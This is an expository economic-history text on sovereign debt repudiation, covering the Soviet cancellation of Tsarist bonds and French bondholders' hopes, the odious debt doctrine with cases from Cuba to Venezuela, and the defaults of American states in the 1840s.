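The decree made exceptions for Russians but not for small foreign bondholders, such as French shopkeepers. Russians of small means could exchange up to 10,000 roubles of cancelled domestic bonds for a new Soviet loan. Deposits in state savings banks remained valid, cooperatives and local councils could claim compensation, and short-term treasury bills continued to circulate as money. The new government was trying to protect residents whose support it needed, as the domestic theory of repayment would predict. Inflation soon wiped out most of what it had spared.

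### Whether Russia could pay

Russia could not have paid its foreign debts in full in 1918. Interest at 5 per cent on 16 billion roubles would have been 800 million a year, more than half of the country's export earnings in 1913. By 1918 foreign trade had almost stopped, a civil war was beginning, and the government was printing money to cover its spending.

The Soviet government still had gold, and it chose which creditors to pay. In March 1918 it signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk with Germany, whose army had occupied much of western Russia. As a consequence, Oosterlinck reports, the Soviets recognised German-held bonds. In August they promised gold to cover the interest and matured bonds. They shipped some in September, but renounced the treaty in November, two days after Germany signed the armistice. The German army near Petrograd had given German creditors leverage that the French, who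 held only a written promise, lacked.

Ten years later, inability to pay was a much weaker excuse. The economy had roughly regained its pre-war size, and the government was paying its own trade debts on time. Exports were still less than half their 1913 level, so full payment remained unrealistic, but partial payment was possible. In 1927 Soviet negotiators offered France 60 million gold francs a year for 62 years if France arranged $120 million in new credits. The annual payment would have been only about 1.5 per cent of Russia's 1913 export earnings. The two sides never reached a deal.

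### Why investors still bought the bonds

Oosterlinck collected the daily Paris prices of the 1906 bond for 1918 and 1919. When rumours of the decree arrived in January 1918, the price fell within days from 56 to 50.75 per cent of face value. The day after the decree was published, it stood at 55. Over the two years the price averaged 56.1 and never fell below 45. In October 1919 it was back at 62.5. By comparison, a German bond traded in London during the Second World War never rose above 20.

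Investors valued the cancelled Russian bond at roughly half the price of a safe one. The magazine International Viewpoint calls the gap between Russian and French bonds slim, because French government bonds were then trading at 61 to 65. But France's standard bond paid only 3 per cent interest, while the Russian bond promised 5. At the same yield, a trusted Russian bond would have cost more than 100.

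That is still a high price for a promise that the debtor has disowned. Oosterlinck's explanation is that investors were betting on four possible payers:

- **A White victory.** The Bolsheviks' opponents in the civil war, known as the Whites, accepted the debts because they wanted Allied support. Their leader in Siberia, Admiral Kolchak, did so in November 1918.
- **The French government.** France had repaid its citizens about half of what they lost when Mexico repudiated Maximilian's debts. In January 1918 it guaranteed interest on the Russian bonds for that month, and then for February too. It stopped after Russia made peace with Germany.
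- **The new border states.** Poland, Finland and the Baltic countries had left the empire, and under the Treaty of Berlin of 1878, states that left the Ottoman Empire had to take on part of its debt. A short-lived Ukrainian government promised to pay some interest.
- **The Soviets themselves.** They repeatedly hinted at paying part of the debt in return for peace. In February 1919 Lenin suggested to a French envoy that Russia could pay the bondholders out of its natural resources.

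Investors also considered Germany a possible source of repayment. The Treaty of Versailles reserved Russia's right to claim reparations, and a restored Russian government might have used that money to repay its lenders.

Economists call this a "peso problem", after the Mexican peso of the early 1970s. Contracts to deliver pesos in the future traded at a discount for years because investors expected a devaluation, which came only in 1976. Someone who looked only at the years before 1976 would have thought the discount irrational. Similarly, buyers of Russian bonds may have judged the odds sensibly and still lost money.

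### Separating the hopes

Oosterlinck first looked for days on which the price moved unusually far and matched them with the news. On 30 April 1918, the price rose 8.7 per cent amid rumours of a counter-revolution. In October 1919, when a White army reached Orel on the way to Moscow, it rose 8 per cent in three days. In December it fell nearly 6 per cent in three days after a revolt against Kolchak.

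Official statements affected the bond price less. Kolchak's acceptance of the debt raised it by only 1.6 per cent, presumably because investors already expected him to accept. When the Soviets offered to discuss the debt in December 1918, the price rose by 9 per cent in a week, but later offers like it had almost no effect because no payment followed.

This method cannot easily separate the effects of events that happen at the same time. The price jumped by 5.3 per cent on 26 September 1918, the day of Ukraine's promise, but the Allies also began their final offensive on the Western Front that day. A French victory would have raised the price of any security in Paris. News from Russia could also take days or weeks to arrive, and the price even rose after the Bolsheviks killed the Tsar.

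Landon-Lane and Oosterlinck (2005), in *Hope springs eternal… French bondholders and the Soviet Repudiation (1915-1919)*, therefore used the French 3 per cent bond as a measure of the whole Paris market. Their structural vector autoregression predicts each bond's movements from the recent history of both bonds. It then divides the unpredicted movements into those from the French market and those specific to the Russian bond. If both bonds fell after a German attack, for example, the model would attribute much of the Russian bond's fall to the French market. A fall in the Russian bond alone would count as a Russian shock.

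They found no major Russian shocks before the revolution of 1917. The shocks in 1918 mostly reflected bailouts or hopes of partial bailouts, and those in 1919 reflected Soviet negotiations or the fortunes of the White armies.

A comparison of bond prices in Paris and London supports the 1918 result. Each bond's serial number tied it to one stock exchange, and the war had stopped traders from moving bonds between countries to profit from price differences. In late January 1918 prices recovered in Paris, where the French government had guaranteed the interest, while the same bonds kept falling in London. The difference is hard to explain by events in Russia. Bernal, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2008), in *Observing bailout expectations during a total eclipse of the sun*, also found that bailouts create moral hazard among creditors, who take more risks when they expect a rescue.

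None of these studies can show how much of the price of 56 reflected expected repayment by each possible payer, because they explain changes in the price rather than its level. Suppose investors saw a 10 per cent chance that a White government would repay 100 and an 80 per cent chance that France would pay 50. The bond would be worth 50. It would also be worth 50 if those chances were 40 per cent and 20 per cent. Steady hope of a French bailout could therefore hold the price up for two years without causing a jump that the model could detect.

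The prices also call for some caution, because records show how often they changed but not how many bonds investors traded. For months at a time there was almost no trading. A bondholder with many bonds to sell might not have found a buyer at 56.

### What the bondholders received

At the Genoa conference in 1922, the Allied governments demanded that Soviet Russia recognise its old debts and return or pay for the foreign property it had nationalised. Their claims came to about 18 billion gold roubles. The Soviets replied with a bill of 39 billion for the damage caused by Allied troops and the Allied blockade during the civil war. They were prepared to recognise the pre-war debts if the Allies cancelled the war debts and provided new credit, but the conference failed. During the conference, Germany and Russia signed a separate treaty dropping their financial claims against each other.

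The United States recognised the Soviet Union in November 1933. In an exchange of letters with President Franklin Roosevelt, the Soviet foreign minister Maxim Litvinov transferred Soviet claims on Russian assets in America to the American government. The Soviets also agreed in principle to pay at least $75 million towards Russian state debts, as extra interest on a new loan, but talks on the loan collapsed. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, the United States collected about $9 million from the assets and distributed it in 1959. Holders of Russia's 1916 dollar bonds later put their share at about 4 per cent of the bonds' value.

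Britain settled with the Soviet Union in July 1986. The agreement released Tsarist assets that had been in British banks since 1917, and these covered a small fraction of the bonds' face value. In return, the Soviets gained access to the London capital market. They insisted that they were acting voluntarily and had not inherited the debt.

In November 1996, almost eighty years after the decree, Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, less than a tenth of the estimated value of the French claims. The two countries signed the final agreement the following May. Under the agreement, the payment is not an admission of liability. Aris (2026), in *Russia demands US fund withdraw $225.8bn Tsarist bond lawsuit*, puts the number of French claimants at about 300,000, which makes the average payment roughly $1,300. Russia wanted a normal financial reputation by then, and had sold its first international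 bond since the fall of the Soviet Union days before the 1996 deal.

What holders received therefore depended mostly on their nationality:

| Bondholders | Who paid | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Their own government | Full repayment |
| Italians | Their own government | Italian bonds for about half of face value |
| Germans | The Soviet government | A promise of gold in 1918, while the German army was a threat |
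| Americans | A fund of Russian assets in the United States | About 4 per cent, in 1959 |
| British | A fund of Russian assets in Britain | A small fraction, after 1986 |
| French | Their own government, then Russia | The right to use some unpaid interest to buy French bonds in 1918, then less than 10 per cent after 1996 |

### What refusal cost the Soviet state

The repudiation closed the long-term bond market to the Soviet Union for most of its existence. The Soviet government sold almost no bonds to the Western public until 1988, after the British settlement. Western governments were also slow to recognize the Soviet Union. Britain and France did so in 1924, and the United States in 1933.

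The creditors did not stay united. Britain signed a trade agreement in 1921 that postponed settlement of the debts. In 1926 the German government guaranteed 300 million marks of credit for exports to the Soviet Union. Western manufacturers wanted Soviet orders, and a country that refused to fill them risked losing the business to a rival.

Most of this credit was short-term and expensive. When grain prices collapsed after 1929, the Soviet government had to export much more grain to pay its bills, and it kept exporting it during the famine of 1932 and 1933. Long-term loans might have eased the pressure, though the government itself chose to export food while its people starved.

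No one can say how much of the lost credit and trade was due to the repudiation. The Soviets had also seized foreign companies, put all foreign trade under a state monopoly and called for revolution in the countries they wanted to borrow from, which would have made lenders wary even if the old bonds had been in good standing. But the repudiation also saved the state up to 800 million roubles a year in interest. The leaders who cancelled the debt stayed in power, and their successors settled the claims for very little decades later, when they wanted to borrow again.

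### Century-old bonds in American courts

In June 2025 the Delaware company Noble Capital RSD sued Russia, its finance ministry, its central bank and its National Wealth Fund in a federal court in Washington for at least $225.8 billion. The claim is based on $25 million of dollar bonds that Russia sold in New York in December 1916. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Investment Fund Sues Russia* reports that the company wants payment from Russian state assets frozen in the United States.

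The claim is so large because of interest and a gold clause, which tied payment to the value of gold. Gold cost $20.67 an ounce in 1916 and about $3,300 when Noble Capital sued, so the clause would raise the original $25 million to about $4 billion. Simple interest at 5.5 per cent since 1918 would bring the total to about $27 billion, and compound interest to more than $1 trillion. Noble Capital claims an amount between these two totals but does not explain in its complaint how it calculated it. Russia's lawyers say Noble Capital owns a single $1,000 bond, which it bought online for about $50, according to Kancelaria Skarbiec. The court has not ruled on that point.

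In 1986 a group of holders of the same bonds, led by the firm Carl Marks, won judgments against the Soviet Union, which had not appeared in court. A judge cancelled the judgments the following year, ruling that the 1976 immunity statute did not apply to such old conduct. The Supreme Court rejected that reading of the statute in another case in 2004, so Noble Capital can argue that the statute covers its claim.

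Russia asked the court to dismiss the suit on 28 January 2026. It argues that the Carl Marks ruling still binds later owners of the bonds and that the decision not to pay was made outside the United States. It also says that modern Russia is one of fifteen states that emerged from the Soviet Union, none of which took on the Tsar's debts. Its lawyers have reserved another strong argument, that the time limit for suing expired long ago. Both sides have finished their written arguments, but Judge Dabney Friedrich had not published a decision by 8 September 2026.

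A related company, Noble Capital LLC, sued China in 2023 for $11.5 billion over bonds that Chinese governments issued between 1898 and 1913 to pay for railways, war indemnities and other expenses. The Republic of China stopped paying in 1939 but reaffirmed the debt in 1947. The communists took power in 1949, repudiated the bonds in 1953 and have refused to pay American holders ever since. In 1984 a court in Alabama dismissed an earlier suit because of China's immunity.

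Noble Capital tried to avoid the problem of age by relying on new bonds. The old contracts promised that no later loan would rank ahead of or equal to them, and Noble Capital argued that China broke this promise by selling dollar bonds to American investors in 2020 and 2021. Judge Ali dismissed the suit in September 2025 (*Noble Capital LLC v. People's Republic of China*). He found that the real injury was China's failure to pay the old bonds, which it had issued and defaulted on in China. The new bonds waived China's immunity only for disputes connected with them.

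The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Does China Have to Pay Qing Dynasty Bonds?* adds that the last of the old bonds matured in 1960, so even the most generous time limit would have expired in 1972. Noble Capital's appeal was still pending in September 2026. It may affect the Russian suit, which is before the same trial court, but Noble Capital has a better argument there on one point, because Russia sold the 1916 bonds in New York and promised to pay them there.

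## Odious debt and a new regime's right to refuse

The Bolsheviks argued that a people need not repay money that its rulers borrowed to oppress it. Nine years after their decree, Alexander Sack, a Russian émigré lawyer in Paris, published a much narrower version of this argument as a legal doctrine. Governments have since cited the doctrine to contest debts left by dictators and colonial powers, but they have usually still negotiated with their creditors.

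### Why debts normally survive a revolution

Under international law, a new government inherits the debts of the one it replaces. The standard reasoning, as Ludington and Gulati give it in *A Convenient Untruth*, is that the state is the borrower, a government is only its agent, and the state continues to exist when the government falls. The rule also has a practical basis, because bonds often run for decades and few people would buy them if every change of government could cancel them.

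Lawyers treat changes of territory, as when a state breaks up or loses a province, separately from changes of regime. Megliani (2024), in *The Odious Debt Doctrine*, describes several competing theories for these cases, including one in which the new state inherits the debts and another in which it owes nothing because the promises were personal to the old sovereign. In practice the parties usually negotiate. When Czechoslovakia split, for example, the Czech Republic and Slovakia divided most of its debts two to one, in line with their populations. A 1983 United Nations convention calls for the new state to take on an "equitable proportion" of the debt in such cases, but it leaves out the debts of fallen regimes and has never come into force.

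### Sack's three conditions

Sack's 1927 treatise defended the ordinary rule and allowed an exception. If a despot borrows to strengthen his rule and repress the population, Sack wrote, the loan is "a personal debt of the power that has incurred it" and falls with that power, in the translation given in Probe International's *The Doctrine of Odious Debts*. His argument has three premises:

1. The people did not consent to the loan.
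2. They did not benefit from it.
3. The lender knew both of these things.

If all three conditions hold, the debt belongs to the fallen regime and the new government may refuse to repay it. In *Odious Debt*, Jayachandran and Kremer (2004) compare this to private law. A person does not have to repay money that a fraudster borrows in her name, and a company does not have to honour a contract that its chief executive had no authority to sign.

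Sack protected creditors by putting the burden of proof on the new government and limiting the odious debt exception to cases where the facts were beyond dispute. Ludington and Gulati think he also required a change of territory, while Megliani reads him as covering changes of government too. If Ludington and Gulati are right, campaigners who cite Sack against the debts of fallen dictators are using a broader doctrine than his.

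### Three hard cases

If a dictator borrows money without the people's consent but uses it to build hospitals, the debt stands because the people benefited. Most real borrowing, however, only partly benefits the people. Thomas Baty, who reviewed Sack's book, pointed out that a despot's banker could protect himself by stipulating that part of the loan was for blackboards and test tubes.

Megliani would sort the spending by type and have the new government repay only the benefit. Suppose the dictator borrowed 100 and spent 40 on hospitals, 30 on office equipment that is now worth 10, and 30 on prisons for his opponents. The new government would owe 40 for the hospitals, 10 for the equipment and nothing for the prisons, or 50 in total. But if the dictator would otherwise have built the hospitals out of taxes, the loan freed that tax money for something else, perhaps more prisons.

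Under the doctrine of odious debt, a democracy that borrows for an unjust war has to repay the loan, even if the war brings its people only losses and the lenders know it. Its voters chose the parliament that approved the loan, so they consented to it by Sack's test. The doctrine protects people from their own rulers, so it doesn't protect foreigners harmed by the war.

Some advocates of a wider doctrine ask whether parliament authorised the loan, rather than whether the borrower was a dictator. Mozambique's Constitutional Council took a similar approach in 2019 and 2020, when it declared three state-backed loans to public companies invalid because the government had bypassed parliament.

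The third premise is hardest to apply when the lender has sold the bond to someone who knows nothing of its history. If the buyer's ignorance makes the debt valid, a bank can finance a torturer and then sell the bond to a pension fund. If the debt remains invalid, buyers have to investigate how the government spent the money, and small savers lose money because of what the bankers knew. Commercial law often protects a buyer who pays a fair price without knowing of a defect, which favours the bondholder. One of Mozambique's three loans had already become tradable bonds, and the government agreed new terms with the holders in 2019 despite the ruling.

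### Cuba and Costa Rica

Spain had sold bonds backed by Cuban taxes and used the proceeds to fight Cuba's independence movement. After defeating Spain in 1898, the United States argued that Spain had imposed this debt on the Cubans by force and without their consent. Neither Cuba nor the United States took on the debt in the peace treaty.

The bondholders kept their claim on Spain, which had guaranteed the bonds, so the treaty settled which state would pay the debt rather than cancelling it. The United States also paid Spain $20 million for the Philippines, a payment Megliani considers disguised compensation. The United States did not apply its argument consistently. In 1905 it took over the Dominican customs houses to pay debts that earlier Dominican rulers had run up.

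Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in January 1917 and left the country in August 1919. The restored government voided his contracts with private parties, and Britain took up the claims of the Royal Bank of Canada and an oil company. William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, arbitrated the dispute. His award appears in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

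Taft rejected Costa Rica's argument that a usurper's contracts could not bind the state, and asked whether each claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government. The bank's claim failed this test. As the regime was collapsing, the bank had paid out $200,000, half to Tinoco for expenses abroad and half to his brother as four years' salary and costs for a diplomatic post in Italy. Taft concluded that the bank knew the brothers would keep the money. He still gave the bank a $100,000 mortgage on the brother's property, which Costa Rica had obtained from his widow. The oil company lost because only one chamber had approved its tax exemptions, while Tinoco's constitution required approval by the whole Congress.

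The Tinoco case is often cited as support for Sack, but Taft's reasoning was closer to the ordinary law on dishonest agents, under which a bank that helps an official take public money cannot recover it from the public. Taft did not ask whether Costa Ricans had consented to the loan, and by his reasoning an honest loan to pay Tinoco's police might have bound Tinoco's successors. He also required the bank to prove that the money had gone to a legitimate public use, while Sack would have put the burden of proof on Costa Rica.

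### Iraq and Ecuador

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, senior American officials suggested that Iraqis should not have to pay for Saddam Hussein's weapons and palaces. The free-market Cato Institute and the charity Oxfam called for relief. Iraq's National Assembly endorsed a statement that the debts were odious and not legally enforceable. But the American government soon dropped the argument. According to Jayachandran and Kremer, this was largely because it feared that other debtors would use the same argument to escape legitimate debts.

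Iraq negotiated instead, while the UN Security Council shielded its oil revenue from creditors. In November 2004 the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, agreed to cancel 80 per cent of the roughly $39 billion Iraq owed its members. Most private creditors later accepted similar losses. Iraq got rid of most of the debt without having to prove what Saddam had done with each loan.

Ecuador went further and stopped paying some of its debt. In 2007 President Rafael Correa appointed a commission to audit the country's debts, and in November 2008 it reported that much of the foreign debt was illegal and illegitimate. The next month Correa stopped paying interest on bonds worth about $3.2 billion, although the state had the money, and kept paying on another bond.

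The bonds fit Sack's conditions poorly. A civilian government had issued them in 2000 in exchange for older debt, and many holders had bought them on the open market. Correa never got a court to endorse the commission's findings. In 2009 Ecuador offered to buy the bonds back for about 35 cents on the dollar, and the holders of more than 90 per cent accepted. Five years later Ecuador sold bonds abroad again. The audit gave Correa a public justification, but investors sold so cheaply because they feared that he would pay them nothing.

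### Why courts have not adopted the doctrine

No court is known to have clearly rested a judgment on Sack's doctrine. China told the American government in 1983 that its imperial railway bonds were odious, but the Alabama court dismissed the case over them because China had immunity. Iran later invoked the doctrine against a pre-revolutionary debt at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. In 1996 the tribunal held that the doctrine belonged to the law of state succession and did not apply to a change of government, so it did not have to decide whether the doctrine was valid.

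Treaties contain little that a court could apply, and state practice is too inconsistent to have created a customary rule. Megliani notes that newly independent states did not rely on the odious debt doctrine when they settled colonial debts, and that most scholars do not regard it as custom. International courts can also consult the writings of leading scholars, which helps to explain why campaigners described Sack as a former tsarist minister and the foremost authority on public debt. Ludington and Gulati searched his papers and found that both descriptions were false.

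To refuse to enforce an odious debt, a national court needs a rule in the law that governs the contract, usually that of New York or England. Megliani thinks this would require a statute, and that American and British lawmakers would hesitate to pass one. Under such a statute, an odious loan would be an illegal contract, and judges might refuse to let the lender recover even the principal. Britain passed a law in 2010 that limits what creditors can collect from the poorest countries, after a London court ordered Zambia to pay $15.4 million to an investment company. But the limit depends on what the country can afford, not on who borrowed the money or why.

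Debtors have more success with narrower defences, such as bribery or a lack of authority to borrow. In 2024 the High Court in London ruled for Mozambique against the shipbuilder Privinvest, which had bribed the finance minister to obtain guarantees for the disputed loans. The judge did not have to decide whether Mozambique's government was despotic.

### Declaring a regime odious in advance

Any government can call its predecessor's debts odious. After annexing Austria in 1938, Nazi Germany refused to honour loans that the League of Nations had arranged for Austria. The loans had required Austria to remain independent, and Germany said this condition was against the interests of the Austrian people.

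Jayachandran and Kremer propose that an outside body, such as the UN Security Council, should judge regimes before they borrow. It would declare that a named dictator's future debts will not bind his successors. The United States and the European Union would change their laws so that creditors could not seize a successor's property to collect those debts.

The proposal relies on the reputation theory of repayment. If lenders will not hold a refusal against the dictator's successor, the successor can refuse without losing access to credit, so it will not repay. Lenders who foresee this will not lend to the dictator.

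In Jayachandran and Kremer's model, lending to every regime and lending only to legitimate ones can both be stable, depending on what lenders expect successors to do. A public declaration that a regime is odious could move lenders to lending only to legitimate regimes. A bank that ignored the declaration would risk losing its money, whereas a company that breaks a trade embargo can make a profit. South Africa's apartheid government kept borrowing from private banks through the 1980s despite trade sanctions. After the major powers cut off IMF loans to Franjo Tudjman's government in Croatia in 1997, commercial banks lent it another $2 billion.

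The body would judge only future loans because a judge of past loans could favour a poor country at its creditors' expense. Lenders would anticipate this and stop lending to honest governments too. Judging in advance would also largely solve the problem of the innocent buyer, since anyone could check whether a bond was issued after the declaration.

The proposal would do little about regimes that already cannot borrow or that have powerful allies. Jayachandran and Kremer concede that the major powers would probably have protected Saddam when he was borrowing. Any permanent member of the Security Council could also veto a declaration against itself, so the proposal would be of little use against the most powerful states.

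### Whether the doctrine would make loans dearer

A doctrine that applied to past loans would probably raise the cost of borrowing for poor countries. If a safe bond pays 5 per cent, a 1 per cent chance each year that a new government will void the whole debt raises the rate a lender needs to about 6.1 per cent. An honest government would also pay the higher rate if lenders feared that its successor would call it corrupt. Brookings' *Odious Debt* sets out the reply that declaring regimes odious in advance would make lending to other governments safer and therefore cheaper. Nobody has tried this system, so there is no evidence of its effect on interest rates.

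Some governments have paid a former regime's debts because they feared losing credit. Daniel Ortega, whose Sandinista movement overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in Nicaragua in 1979, said he would repudiate its debts but changed his mind when his Cuban allies advised against it. South Africa's democratic government distanced itself from a popular campaign to cancel apartheid-era debt.

In *Rethinking Sovereign Debt*, Lienau doubts that markets need every new regime to repay its predecessor's debts. She argues that creditors have judged the same repudiation in opposite ways, and that the expectation of repayment became stricter during the twentieth century for political rather than economic reasons. New Books Network's *Odette Lienau, Rethinking Sovereign Debt* quotes her as saying that the world can now imagine prosecuting a fallen regime's leaders while asking their victims to repay its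 debts.

The Soviet case only partly supports her argument. Western governments did business with Moscow despite the unpaid bonds because they wanted trade, not because they accepted the repudiation.

### Venezuela's debts in 2026

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, when the country owed at least $150 billion. Birenbaum and Swift (2026) argue in *How to Tackle Venezuela’s (and the World’s) ‘Odious Debt’ Problem* that much of this debt paid for corruption and repression, and they single out China's secretive oil-backed loans. As in 1898, the argument suits the United States because a rival would bear the loss.

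Venezuela's government is badly placed to use the odious debt argument. Delcy Rodríguez, who became interim president two days after Maduro's capture, had been his vice-president, so she would have to disown the debts of a government in which she had served. Her government has chosen to negotiate, and launched a restructuring on 13 May (Shen, 2026, *Green Light, Red Tape*). In October it was still promising the next steps "very soon", according to La República's *Venezuela promete avanzar “muy pronto” en cuanto a la reestructuración* (2026). García-Contreras (2026), in *Rubio y Bessent ante la deuda venezolana*, also draws a lesson in favour of negotiation from Iraq, which escaped its default by getting creditors to accept losses, not by declaring Saddam's debts illegitimate.

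Disputes over individual claims are still likely. In *Venezuela's Debt Restructuring*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects creditors themselves to want invalid claims of dubious origin kept out of a deal, since those claims would compete with theirs for the same money. Bonds are harder to challenge. A federal appeals court in New York refused to let Venezuelan law block the enforcement of nearly $3 billion of defaulted bonds, according to Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds*.

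### How a new regime could use the argument

A new regime would have its best case against a lender that dealt directly with a dictator, knew where the money was going and still holds the loan. Even then, a foreign court would probably enforce the contract unless the regime could also prove bribery or a lack of authority. The odious debt doctrine is more useful in negotiations, where it can help win over other governments and justify paying some creditors less than others. It may also limit the damage to the regime's reputation if investors believe that it is repudiating only odious loans.

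A powerful state that borrows under its own law needs the doctrine even less in court, because a new government can change that law. The new government might still want a principle to reassure the lenders and allies it wants to keep. But Sack's doctrine covers only loans whose lenders knew they were financing oppression, so it does not justify cancelling the pensions of people who never lent to the old government, or refusing to repay bondholders who lent in good faith to an elected one.

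## Repudiation by American states and the Confederacy

In 1842 the Mississippi legislature repudiated $5 million of bonds that investors had bought in good faith. Mississippi was one of nine American borrowers that defaulted in the early 1840s. Their creditors could not sue them or hope for a naval blockade to force payment, but most of the nine resumed payment within a few years.

### Borrowing against land

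New York's Erie Canal, begun in 1817, earned more in tolls than the state had expected, and other states wanted canals, railways and banks of their own. By 1841 American states owed $198 million. In *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*, Wallis, Sylla and Grinath (2004) show that the states had borrowed more than half of this since 1837, despite a financial panic that year, and had put about a third of it into banks.

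States in the west borrowed so much because they expected to collect far more land tax. Settlers and speculators bought millions of acres of federal land in the 1830s, but the western states had agreed not to tax this land until five years after each sale. Legislators and lenders could therefore see a much larger tax base coming. In *Land, Debt, and Taxes*, the same three economists calculate how much debt it could support:

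Debt = (taxable acres × value per acre × tax rate) ÷ interest rate

In 1836 Indiana, which had a yearly budget of about $50,000, authorised $10 million of borrowing at 5 per cent. It expected to have 15 million taxable acres by 1841, worth $5 to $10 each. A 0.4 per cent tax on that land would cover the interest on $6 million to $12 million of debt, and the state could also tax other property. But by 1842 land was worth only $3.73 an acre, enough to support about $4.4 million of debt at that rate. Indiana set its tax at 0.4 per cent, a very high rate for the time, and collected $393,000, which was less than the $500,000 of interest on its canal debts.

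Eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted:

| Borrower | Debt per head, 1841 | Main use of the money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $74 | Banks | Repudiated its bank bonds in 1842 |
| Louisiana | $68 | Banks | Accepted one bank's bonds but never paid interest on $21 million issued to three others |
| Maryland | $32 | Canals and railways | Resumed payment in 1848 |
| Illinois | $28 | Canals and railways | Resumed payment in 1846 |
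| Arkansas | $27 | Banks | Stayed in default for decades and repudiated most of the debt after the Civil War |
| Michigan | $26 | Canals and railways | Repudiated some bonds and repaid the rest |
| Pennsylvania | $19 | Canals and railways | Resumed payment in 1845 |
| Mississippi | $19 | Banks | Repudiated the Union Bank bonds in 1842 |
| Indiana | $19 | Canals and railways | Resumed payment in 1847 |

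Alabama owed $26 per person, also mostly for banks, but it brought back direct taxes in 1842 and kept paying. Pennsylvania could probably have avoided default too. For years it had borrowed to pay the interest on earlier loans because its politicians did not want to tax property. It introduced a property tax only after defaulting, and resumed payment once the tax brought in enough.

### Mississippi's bank bonds

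All five repudiations involved banks that had defaulted. The southern states usually gave their bonds to a bank in exchange for shares. The bank sold the bonds to investors and lent the money to planters, who mortgaged their land to the bank. The bank was supposed to pay the bondholders out of the dividends on the state's shares. When land prices fell, the planters stopped paying the banks, and the banks stopped paying the bondholders.

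Voters saw little reason to pay more tax for loans that had gone to rich planters. In Arkansas, the 284 shareholders of the Real Estate Bank owed it $1.5 million, while all its other borrowers together owed $424,000. Michigan, by contrast, had sold bonds on credit to banks that failed before they finished paying, so it repudiated $2.3 million of bonds for which it said it had received nothing. Indiana and Illinois had also sold bonds on credit to banks that failed, but they settled with their creditors.

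Mississippi gave three reasons for refusing to pay the bonds it had issued to the Union Bank:

1. The state constitution required two successive sessions of the legislature to approve any borrowing. They had both approved the original law, but the legislature then amended it and passed the amended version only once.
2. The law forbade selling the bonds below face value. The buyer, a Pennsylvania bank, had paid in instalments the following year but earned interest from the day of the contract, so in effect it had paid less.
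3. The contract made the bonds payable in England at an outdated exchange rate. This meant repaying about $1,095 for every $1,000 borrowed, which also amounted to a sale below face value.

Wallis and colleagues call these reasons technicalities, and think the state really refused to pay because it felt, with some justification, that the bank had robbed it. They also find that Mississippi's property tax alone brought in more than the $250,000 a year the state owed in interest on these bonds. This comparison leaves out the state's other expenses, but Mississippi never paid even part of the interest.

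Mississippi also stopped paying $2 million in older bonds it had issued for the Planters' Bank. According to Time, courts ruled against the state on both sets of bonds but could not make the legislature pay. In 1876 Mississippi amended its constitution to forbid the state to "assume, redeem, secure, or pay" any debt on either set. It kept the ban as section 258 of its 1890 constitution, which is still in force.

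### A test of the reputation theory

The bondholders had nobody to enforce their claims. Before Mississippi repudiated, the Rothschild bank drafted an appeal for the British government to pass on to Washington, but the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, refused. "British subjects who buy foreign securities do so at their own risk", he replied, as quoted in Lemieux's *The American States' Debt Crisis of the 1840s* (2012). Foreign investors also wanted Congress to take over the states' debts, but American Heritage's *Debts We Never Paid* reports that the campaign made little progress.

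The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution closed the federal courts to most bondholders. It bars those courts from hearing a suit against a state by citizens of another state or of a foreign country. The states adopted it after the Supreme Court alarmed them in 1793 by allowing a citizen of South Carolina to sue Georgia.

*Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default* (English 1996) uses the state defaults to test competing theories of repayment. Creditors could not sue the states, and they could not use military force or trade sanctions against one state because it belonged to a large country with a single economy. If fear of sanctions were the only reason to repay, none of the states would have repaid. Most eventually repaid in full, and English concludes that they did so to keep their access to capital markets, as the reputation theory predicts.

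Investors distinguished between the states when pricing their bonds. Bi and Traum (2016), in *Sovereign Risk and Fiscal (In)attention*, compare prices in January 1838 and January 1843. Bonds with a face value of $100 fell by less than $20 for New York and by $30 for Ohio, neither of which defaulted. They fell by almost $60 for Maryland and Pennsylvania, and by close to $70 for Indiana and Illinois. Ohio's bonds returned almost to face value in 1843, while those of Indiana and Illinois did not regain their old prices until 1855, eight or nine years after payments resumed. Investors seem to have remembered these defaults longer than defaults in recent decades, after which the extra interest on a defaulter's bonds disappeared within a few years.

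The repudiators' later borrowing fits the theory less well. Mississippi and Florida borrowed little before the Civil War, but Louisiana borrowed for railways in the 1850s despite the bank bonds it had not honoured. *Credible Commitments and Constitutional Constraints*, a study of the same crisis, finds that many of the defaulting states returned to the market fairly quickly and on good terms. Constitutional limits on borrowing may have helped by reassuring lenders about states with bad records. Between 1842 and 1852, eleven states adopted constitutions that required new taxes and voters' approval for new debt. These limits also make it hard to tell whether a state that did not borrow was unable or unwilling to.

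"Repaid in full" also needs some qualification, because *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure*, an earlier paper by Wallis, Grinath and Sylla, finds that three of the states substantially renegotiated their debts. Indiana's creditors, for example, accepted a canal in place of half of what the state owed them. *Default, Settlement, and Signalling*, by Cole, Dow and English (1994), models how such a deal can restore a state's credit. In the model, lenders shut out a defaulter until it makes a partial repayment, which signals that it is likely to honour new loans.

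English's test is good evidence against the view that only sanctions make states pay. It is weaker at separating the effect of reputation from that of domestic politics, because residents of the defaulting states held some of the bonds and many voters wanted more canals and railways. The states that resumed payment did so as their tax revenue recovered, so part of the pattern reflects ability to pay.

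### Repudiation after Reconstruction

During Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, the federal army oversaw the creation of new governments in the defeated South. Black men could vote for these governments, which borrowed heavily, especially to subsidise railways. White Democrats regained power in the 1870s, often through violence and fraud against black voters. They and their supporters regarded the Reconstruction governments as corrupt and illegitimate, and refused to repay much of what those governments had borrowed. According to *Default, Borrowing Costs, and Fiscal Constitutions*, every former Confederate state defaulted and repudiated debts in this period.

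This resembles the odious debt argument, but it was weak by Sack's standard because the Reconstruction governments were elected by a broader electorate than the governments before or after them. Some of the borrowing was wasteful or fraudulent, which supports a narrower complaint about particular bonds. The war had also impoverished the South, so full payment would have been harder than for Mississippi in 1842.

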